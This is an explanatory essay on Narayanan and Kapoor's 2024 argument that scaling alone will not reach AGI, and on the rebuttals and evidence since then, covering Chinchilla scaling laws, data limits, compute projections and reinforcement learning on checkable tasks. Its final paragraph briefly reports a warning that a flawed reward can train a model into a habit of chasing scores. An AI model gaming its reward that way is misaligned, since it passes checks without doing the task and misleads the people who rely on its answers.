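# "AI Scaling Myths": Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extrapolating scaling laws to AGI

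## What scaling laws say and what the essay argued

In "AI scaling myths", an essay published on 27 June 2024 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Scaling means building larger language models and training them on more data with more computing power. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. One definition of AGI the essay offers is AI general enough to do any economically valuable job as effectively as any human.

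Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy, according to Princeton University's *Bio* page. Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was completing a doctorate in computer science at the time of Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil* interview. The newsletter has since become AI as Normal Technology, and the two explained the change in a 2025 update to *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*.

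Narayanan and Kapoor argued against the expectation that trends in language models would hold for many more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and perhaps end in AGI. Its serious backers included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both have credited the discovery of scaling laws with setting them on the path to today's giant models, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) recounts. A more careful version, in a passage that Willison (2023) posted on his blog, is that scaling laws allow precise prediction of "coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be, which gives companies the confidence to spend millions of dollars on a training run. The essay's argument starts by questioning whether those measures reveal much about capability.

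### Loss, perplexity and the Chinchilla formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its parameters, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Two measures of success are standard, and Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, sets them out. For a text of n tokens:

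loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

perplexity = exp(loss)

Lower loss and lower perplexity are both better. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of 1.95 (the natural logarithm of 7) and a perplexity of 7, the same as a random guess among seven equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as models, data and computing power grow. The best-known one comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to the results:

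L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having finitely many parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is roughly 6 × N × D.

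The DeepMind team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula has since been known by that name. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81, which halves its distance from the floor E. If the parameters grow without limit while the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the middle term approaches zero, but the data term doesn't change, so the loss never falls below about 1.85.

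*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and got a noticeably different fit from these constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent had increased the error.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (2022 constants) | Perplexity (2022 constants) | Loss (2024 constants) |
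|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 6.9 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 6.1 | 1.886 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.85 | 6.4 | 1.892 |

The correction keeps the form of the result but lowers the share of avoidable loss that comes from limited data in the Chinchilla example, from about two thirds with the 2022 constants to about half with the 2024 constants. The practical advice has held up better than the numbers behind it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter holds despite sizeable errors in the inputs.

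### From perplexity to abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the loss falls predictably, and called the regularity striking. They objected to inferring from a lower loss that a model is more capable. Scaling laws quantify only the fall in perplexity, a measure they called "more or less irrelevant to end users". Users care about emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. New abilities had come with scale so far, but nobody had found a regularity in their arrival that would justify confidence that further abilities would follow. In a footnote, they allowed that emergence would become predictable if someone found a metric that changes smoothly with scale, but added that such metrics are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

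Chinchilla is a decent test of this. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used the same compute but had four times the parameters and much less training data. Their analysis implied that Chinchilla should have the lower loss, and it did. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text was 7.16, against 7.75 for Gopher. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score by any model to be 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after the paper came out.

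A modest drop in perplexity accompanied broad gains on things people might care about, so "more or less irrelevant" looks too strong. The narrower claim still holds, because the formula didn't predict the size of the MMLU gain or which subjects would get worse. Competitive forecasters also failed to predict the size of the gain, though they underestimated it. The lack of a law for abilities removes a reason to be sure that they will keep coming, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect them to stop.

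The essay also passed over limits on how well the loss itself can be predicted. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for every version of the Chinchilla curve that fitted each set at least as well as the curve produced by the standard procedure. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest training compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, and because the curves are so flat, a large difference in compute corresponds to a small difference in loss. The spread is still very wide for anyone budgeting a training run.

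Narayanan and Kapoor argued that abilities might stop improving if language models learn only the tasks in their training data and cannot extrapolate beyond them. They called the evidence incomplete but leaned towards this view, because the models of the time tended to do poorly on benchmarks that measure how efficiently a system picks up skills for unseen tasks. If this view is right, abilities will plateau once the data represents every task it ever will, because more data will add no new tasks. The loss could still keep falling, since the formula describes how well a model predicts text like its training text. Older kinds of machine-learning model had all levelled off eventually, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might too.

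Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that if the obstacle is which tasks the data represents, it limits what a model can do however efficiently the model learns. This answers the objection that better training methods might extract much more from the same text, since children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. The limit does depend on the set of tasks staying fixed, which is why so much of the essay concerns where new data could come from.

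### Data, human and synthetic

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that companies were already using all the readily available sources of training data. They thought it meaningless to ask when the data would "run out", because more is always available at a higher price. Copyright holders had begun to demand payment, and society might push back against data collection itself.

The Chinchilla results offer an estimate of how much text further scaling would need. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would make the best use of compute if trained on about 216 trillion tokens. Llama 3, which Meta released openly in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion.

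Some people hoped that transcribing all of YouTube would increase the supply of training text by a factor of ten or a hundred. The site holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that much of this is music, still images or game footage with little usable speech. They put the yield well below Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, and expected the removal of duplicates and poor material to cut it by at least another factor of ten. Their estimate depends on the share of video that is speech, for which they gave no figure. Even if every minute were speech, at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute, the site would yield just over 20 trillion words, or roughly 30 trillion tokens. Adding that to Llama 3's 15 trillion would about triple the supply, well short of a tenfold increase.

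Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that developers were using, or could use, synthetic data to increase the volume of training text. Many saw this data, which a model produces, as the solution to a shortage of training text. The uses Narayanan and Kapoor knew of filled particular gaps in mathematics, code and languages with little written material. Nvidia had just released Nemotron 340B, a model geared to generating synthetic data, mainly for alignment, which means shaping how a model behaves. Its uses did not include replacing the existing sources of text for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

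They did grant one spectacular success. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat a world champion in 2016, and its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games as training data. Each program played against itself, doing a great deal of calculation before every move. The resulting games were somewhat better than its neural network could have produced unaided, so training on them improved the network, which then produced even better games with the same amount of calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor described this as using slow, compute-intensive reasoning to generate training data for a fast model that needs little compute.

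The self-play loop works in Go because the game is a closed world. Narayanan and Kapoor thought something similar might help with writing code, but saw no prospect of indefinite self-improvement at an open-ended task like translation. They expected domains where self-play brings large gains to be "the exception rather than the rule". This is probably the forecast that matters most to the essay's case, because a method that worked across many domains would supply the new tasks whose absence the plateau argument relies on.

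### Smaller models, longer training

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that building bigger models did not look like a wise business move, even if it was possible and would unlock new abilities. Many applications that existing models could support had not been built, partly because of cost. Cost matters most for software agents, which may call a model tens or hundreds of times to finish one task.

Developers no longer disclosed the size of their best models, so the authors used prices as a rough proxy:

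- OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was similar or better.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was five times cheaper than Claude 3 Opus, and more capable.
- Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was both cheaper and more capable than Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

At all three companies, the biggest model was apparently not the best one. Price is a loose proxy for size, since prices also fall when hardware and algorithms improve. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor described that trend six months later in *Is AI progress slowing down?* In "AI Scaling Myths", Narayanan and Kapoor noted that when developers did release models with more parameters, they often used designs such as Mixtral 8x22B, in which only a fraction of the parameters are active at a time.

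Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that training compute, by contrast, would grow, because developers were under pressure to shrink models and a smaller model needs more training to reach the same level. Developers pay once to train a model and then again every time someone uses it. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they reported, the lifetime cost of use probably far exceeded the cost of training, whereas ideally the two would be about equal. Meta had moved in that direction by training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with 20 times the compute used for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama.

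The Chinchilla formula can estimate the effect of such a trade. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the 2022 constants give a loss of about 1.95, almost the same as for the 70-billion-parameter example. The smaller model is a ninth of the size but takes about a fifth more compute to train. The 2024 constants give a wider gap, with a loss of 2.02 for the smaller model and 1.97 for the larger. The smaller model uses nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so this approach depends even more on the supply of data.

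### Trends that stop without warning

No exponential trend lasts forever, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it is impossible to tell from the trendline itself when it will end. They offered two precedents. Computer processors' clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers found further increases costly and mostly pointless and stopped competing on them. The processor was no longer what limited a computer's overall performance. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s, as fuel efficiency became more important in the market than speed. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the explanation that regulation was responsible. The United States in effect banned supersonic civil flight over land in 1973, but civil aircraft cruise well below the speed of sound anyway, partly to save fuel.

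Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a version of the airliner story in which the Boeing 747 was a secondary project at a company that had higher hopes for a supersonic aircraft.

In both cases the essay attributed the levelling off to a business decision, which outsiders can hardly predict. The analogies show why extrapolating from a graph is risky, but they don't show how likely a trend is to end, because plenty of other trends continued for decades while sceptics said they would stop. Each analogy also concerns only one measure that stopped growing. Computers kept improving after clock speeds levelled off, and in an exact parallel language models would keep improving by some means other than size.

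### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to picture the history of computing as a ladder rather than treat AGI as a single threshold. Each rung, they wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), is a more flexible and more general way of computing than the last, and it takes less effort to get a computer to perform a new task. Early machines did one job each. The general-purpose computer could do any job for which someone wrote a program. Language models trained to follow instructions, the latest rung in 2024, can take on many tasks from a plain request.

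The rungs are not evenly spaced. Narayanan and Kapoor called the pattern a punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long stable periods broken by sudden change. They argued that an unknown number of rungs remained before AGI, and that researchers had always been terrible at judging how far the current rung would take them or what the next one would be.

The ladder picture explains the word "alone" in the essay's central claim. If AGI is several rungs up and each rung needs a new idea, then making current models larger will not be enough to reach it. But the ladder describes past progress, and the dispute is over whether language models are a low rung or a high one.

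Narayanan and Kapoor observed that company chiefs had been "greatly tamping down AGI expectations", and took this as a sign that scaling might have little more to give. They accused these executives of diluting the meaning of AGI to save face after naive predictions that it would arrive within three years. The executives' caution is weak evidence, for a reason Narayanan and Kapoor later gave themselves. In December 2024 Narayanan and colleagues urged everyone to stop deferring to industry leaders' forecasts, arguing that insiders know little more than outsiders and say what suits their commercial interests. That argument applies to the executives' new caution as much as to their earlier confidence.

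### What the essay did not claim

The essay's subtitle, as it appears in AI Snake Oil's *AI hype* archive, was "Scaling will run out. The question is when." In the text, Narayanan and Kapoor were more guarded. They wrote that there might be "a couple of orders of magnitude" of scaling left, or that it might already be over, and did not claim to know which. A couple of orders of magnitude is a hundredfold increase, so their position is consistent with substantial further growth.

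Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that AI would stop improving. They expected more advances to come, and they described work on self-play beyond games as a valuable direction. When reports in late 2024 suggested that the leading companies were struggling with their next models, Narayanan and colleagues said it was premature to declare model scaling dead and warned against excessive pessimism.

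Narayanan and Kapoor spend little of the essay on their doubts about practical usefulness, which became central to their later work. They raise them in a remark that capability was no longer the barrier to adoption, and in a closing note on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". They had drafted most of their essay before his appeared and did not attempt a full rebuttal. They called his forecast an exercise in extending trendlines, and said that he, like many enthusiasts, conflated benchmark performance with real-world usefulness.

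## The case for extrapolating, and the authors' replies

The best-known case for extrapolating, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, came out in the same month as "AI Scaling Myths". Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, sets out the arithmetic behind his forecast of AGI by 2027. By AGI he meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he complained that others were watering the term down.

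### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner tracks growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as much as a tenfold larger training run. He estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude.

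| Growth in orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess about 5) |

He compared the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and expected another step of about the same size by the end of 2027.

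Under the Chinchilla formula, five more orders of magnitude of effective compute would cut the avoidable part of the loss by about four fifths, if effective compute counts like real compute and parameters and data grow in step from Chinchilla's level. The formula can't be used to convert that reduction into years of schooling. Aschenbrenner bases that conversion on the large gains in ability that past increases brought, an inference Narayanan and Kapoor had called a misreading of scaling laws.

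He separately counts "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and access to tools. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, found that such changes took the same underlying GPT-4 model from 5% to nearly 40% on a set of tasks for software agents.

Aschenbrenner saw a lot of room to extend how long a model can think. He estimated that models in 2024 could coherently use a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. In an experiment with the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing power during play made up for one order of magnitude less in training. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, four orders of magnitude more thinking might help as much as about three more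 of pretraining. Hex has clear rules and a clear winner, so applying its result to language models is more a guess than an estimate.

### The data wall

Aschenbrenner's view on data is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, held more than 100 trillion tokens, but simple deduplication cut that to about 30 trillion, and Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion. Repeating the data helps for a while but adds almost nothing after about 16 passes. He wrote that without something new, the existing approach would run out and "we'd plateau" despite the massive investments, and he saw "a very real chance" of that.

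He expected the companies to find a way around it. A language model in training skims a textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, discusses them, and tries the problems, failing some, before understanding the material. Synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might let models learn more like the student. He pointed to AlphaGo's self-play as a precedent and called finding an equivalent for language models a key research problem. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected self-play to work only rarely outside games.

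So besides scaling, Aschenbrenner's case needs better algorithms, a good deal of unhobbling and a new way of learning from limited data, even though he says it requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph". He could have accepted the essay's central sentence and still forecast AGI by 2027.

Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can extrapolate invention because, although individual discoveries look random, the long-run trend in efficiency is a straight line. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe progress as a ladder of generality, think researchers can't tell what the next rung will be or when they will reach it. The evidence for the straight line comes mostly from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, along with a less certain estimate for language models, and it measures how much less compute researchers needed to reach a given performance. That is some reason to expect training to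 need less compute, but a weaker reason to expect researchers to find a new source of training signal by a particular date.

The sceptics' record is better evidence for him. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best models solved about 5%. The researchers wrote that reaching strong results just by making models bigger was impractical, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Within a year the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. This is strong evidence against confident predictions of a stall, but weaker evidence about scale itself, because models got better at mathematics partly through step-by-step reasoning.

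### When one measure stops improving

Davidmanheim (2024) answered the essay's historical analogies in *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post dated 18 August. He pointed out that when growth in transistor density faltered in the 2010s, energy use per computation and cost per transistor kept falling, and that buyers had never wanted density for its own sake. Similarly, AI developers want generally useful systems, and if one measure reaches its limit, they will look for another way to build them.

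This works well against the essay's example of clock speeds, since by the essay's own account the processor was no longer the bottleneck and customers lost little. It works less well against airliners, because better fuel economy made flying cheaper but didn't help passengers arrive sooner. Whether a stalled measure matters depends on whether people can get what they wanted from it another way, and the history of chips can't show whether that is possible with language models.

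Davidmanheim's examples of other routes were step-by-step prompting, synthetic data for particular subjects, and designs that use only part of a model at a time. He presented these as advances that didn't come simply from following the old scaling laws, so he too was defending continued progress rather than scaling alone. He also shared the essay's distrust of benchmarks, because scores can't go above 100%, test questions leak into training data, and some large tests contain questions that make no sense.

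Finally, he argues that it would be "shockingly convenient" if the limit of AI lay below or close to human intelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks machines can never match people, but Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower claim about what models can learn from a fixed supply of tasks.

### How far computing power could grow

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024 by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, examined physical limits that the essay did not, such as the supply of power and chips. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the researchers asked whether power, chips, data or delays inside the computers would end that trend before 2030. They measured training runs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25.

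| Constraint | Projected supply by 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, in units of Nvidia's H100 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
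| Delays (latency) | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

The latency limit exists because each training step must pass through the whole model and back before the next can begin. Developers can process more tokens in parallel, but beyond a certain point this helps little.

Considering all four constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, using about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Power was likely to be the first constraint to bind. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the power again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. All the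 data centres in the United States were drawing about 20 gigawatts when Epoch AI made this estimate.

Epoch AI's estimate for data has the widest range and is the furthest from Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It starts from about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web, far more than Aschenbrenner's 30 trillion tokens. It then adjusts for quality and repeated use, and adds images, video and audio, which might triple the supply. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?*, an overview of both sides that the essay recommends, the sceptic argues that multimodal data and repetition are one-off gains, while the need for data keeps growing exponentially, eventually leaving a shortfall of a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI and the sceptic can both be right, since Epoch AI's estimate only covers the years to 2030.

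Even the lowest figure in the table is 500 times GPT-4, which is more than the "couple of orders of magnitude" in the essay's hopeful case. The essay looks too pessimistic about physical feasibility. But Narayanan and Kapoor had said that the end of scaling would be a business decision, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

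### Scaling works and users shrug

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded in *Scaling realities* to reports in late 2024 that leading companies were having trouble with their next models. He argued that scaling still worked at a technical level, because more compute kept lowering the loss, but that models were improving more slowly for users, especially average users.

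Lambert thought users were unimpressed because they judged models by chatting with them. GPT-4 already handled ordinary conversation, code and mathematics well enough that it was hard to picture what a much better chatbot would do, and he observed that "robustness is hard to get excited about". If he is right, unimpressed users are poor evidence of a plateau, because they may not be asking for anything difficult. He expected the gains to show up in agents and specialised models instead.

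He had less evidence that scaling still worked. He had heard nothing inside the companies to suggest that it was stopping, although gains had begun to fall slightly below the earlier trend and developers were spending more to make up the difference.

In December 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with their colleague Benedikt Ströbl, rejected that sort of evidence. They argued that an insider's private knowledge is worth at most a few months' lead, which is of little use in a three-year forecast. They also noted that Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and reason to play it down once he was running a start-up with far less capital. These objections bear on Aschenbrenner's argument, which cited industry insiders' optimism as a reason to expect the data problem to be solved. But a commercial motive doesn't make a forecast false, and outsiders had made poor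 forecasts of progress on the MATH benchmark.

They were more even-handed about the models themselves than the essay had been. They wrote that "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4, because models of that class had used most of the readily available data. Further scaling would need new ideas, and nobody outside the companies knew how many had been tried. For instance, training on YouTube's actual video might produce new abilities or do nothing. In a footnote, they called Epoch AI's study a "nice analysis" showing that scaling could continue until 2030.

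They also expected rapid short-term progress from inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a model runs. They thought this progress would be concentrated in areas such as mathematics and code, where it is easier to check an answer than to find one. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, fitted this forecast, with large gains in mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, smaller ones in biology, and almost none in English. They doubted that reasoning could help much with translation into a language whose idioms the model had never learned.

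Narayanan and Kapoor thought Aschenbrenner's idea of models thinking for millions of tokens was still unproven. In one method, a model generates solutions until a checker accepts one. In their coding experiments, a slightly faulty checker could make results peak and then decline after about ten attempts. But they thought the obstacles to using reasoning models as agents looked fairly easy to fix, and that fixing them might bring significant new abilities.

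### From capability to adoption

By April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were relying on a different argument, that inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limit. They made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from which the newsletter later took its name. They compared AI to electricity and expected its transformative effects on the economy to take decades, but said they were not predicting that progress would stop.

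Narayanan and Kapoor were blunter that September, after many people had taken disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their position. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their framework predicts slow timelines "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change whether people accept their position.

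This puts them in conflict with a different part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He agreed that fitting AI into existing workflows was slow, laborious work, but thought a "drop-in remote worker" would let companies skip most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, in regulation, organisations and habits, so a better model doesn't remove them. The change also makes their position harder to test against new models. Rapid gains in ability from scale alone would have been evidence against the 2024 essay, but testing the 2025 thesis means looking at how fast people and institutions change.

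In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and added, "We're not AI skeptics." He limited the framework to a world without a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study AI progress and the bottlenecks to its effects. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they said they expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly".

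### What became of the 2024 claims

In these statements, Narayanan and Kapoor do not withdraw their claim that scaling alone has virtually no chance of leading to AGI. Fast progress is compatible with that claim, since the progress may come from new training methods. But they have largely stopped arguing for it, and the 2025 guide gives a reason: the concept of AGI is so imprecise that people might not know whether they had built it, even afterwards. This imprecision makes the original claim hard to disprove and less informative than it sounded.

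Narayanan and Kapoor's view of benchmarks has hardly changed. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call this remarkably weak evidence about its ability to practise law, because the exam gives more weight to subject knowledge than to skills that are harder to test.

The argument that abilities would level off once the data covered every task has weakened the most, but a version of it survives as a claim about how fast AI can improve. In Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes Narayanan's idea that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in the real world before they can learn from their failures. On this account, more data is available, but collecting it takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

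Narayanan and Kapoor have also softened their view of forecasting. In the 2024 essay, they said AI researchers had always been terrible at judging how far a method would go. In the guide, they called technical progress more predictable than its social effects. They also called the 2021 technical forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, "eerily accurate". They still suspected that the field was unusually bad at finding new paradigms.

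"AI Scaling Myths" predicted in 2024 that self-play would be the exception, useful in games and perhaps in code. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues described rapid progress across tasks with easily verifiable results, and a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended work. The distinction is much the same as in 2024, but far more tasks now fall on the favourable side of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also still make some predictions about AI's abilities. The guide repeats their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had barely discussed self-improving AI because they thought outside bottlenecks would contain it, but they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if such systems arrived. By November 2026, measuring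 progress towards self-improvement was the first item on their research agenda.

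## Did scaling run out? Data, model size and computing power since 2024

The early evidence favoured the essay. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024 because companies reportedly no longer saw enough return from larger pretraining runs. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed many people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Elon Musk's xAI then pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

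A large model can disappoint because scaling has stopped helping, or because competitors have found a way to improve models more for the same money. OpenAI's next steps fit the second explanation better.

### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run

Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Another such step would have taken GPT-5, released in August 2025, to about 10^27 FLOP. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for the run. Scaling up leaked figures for GPT-4 suggests it would have needed 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips for several months. The lower figure would have tied up nearly half of OpenAI's chips while it also had users to serve and experiments to run, and the higher one would have required more chips than it had.

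OpenAI also had a cheaper option. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024, when they learned to train models to reason. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

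OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment. But post-training needs specially prepared data and a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a bigger model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it took the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model. Its spending on computing for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025 according to Epoch AI, including both experiments and final training runs.

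Other companies made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over. For the best models of that period, the second possibility was close to what happened. They had also expected scaling to end because of a business decision, and OpenAI's choice was largely a business decision.

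Epoch AI expected the pause to be short, so it forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would match it in eight months, and each further increase would then be expensive. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* likewise argued that this catch-up gives a one-time boost.

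### Training on tasks with checkable answers

The method behind these savings is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, reasoning at length before it answers. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common version, training then adjusts the parameters in this direction:

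Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt i)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward over all attempts at that problem, and ∇ log p is the direction that makes the attempt more probable. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The model becomes more likely to reason in the ways that worked. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need a constant supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

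Reinforcement learning improves with more compute, much as pretraining does. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* reports that performance still clearly improved when the company used ten times more compute for both reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use.

It is also close to the self-play loop that Narayanan and Kapoor admired in AlphaGo and expected to be an exception outside games. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic was running thousands of reinforcement-learning environments by late 2026, which makes the method hard to call a rare exception. But developers have to supply those environments and a reward for each, so the method hasn't become the indefinite self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor doubted.

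In coding experiments in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found that a faulty checker limits the gains from repeated attempts. If 30% of a model's attempts at a problem are right and pass, and 3% are wrong but pass anyway, a model that keeps trying until something passes will end up with a right answer 91% of the time (30 out of 33), however many attempts it makes. On a harder problem, where only 3% of attempts are right and pass and another 3% are wrong but pass, the figure drops to 50%. Extra attempts mostly go to the harder problems, since answers to the easy ones pass early. So if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, results can peak and then get worse as the number of attempts grows.

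Training has the same weakness, because the formula gives a wrong answer that passes the same reward as a right one. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has warned that intensive training can turn a single flaw in a reward into a habit of chasing scores.
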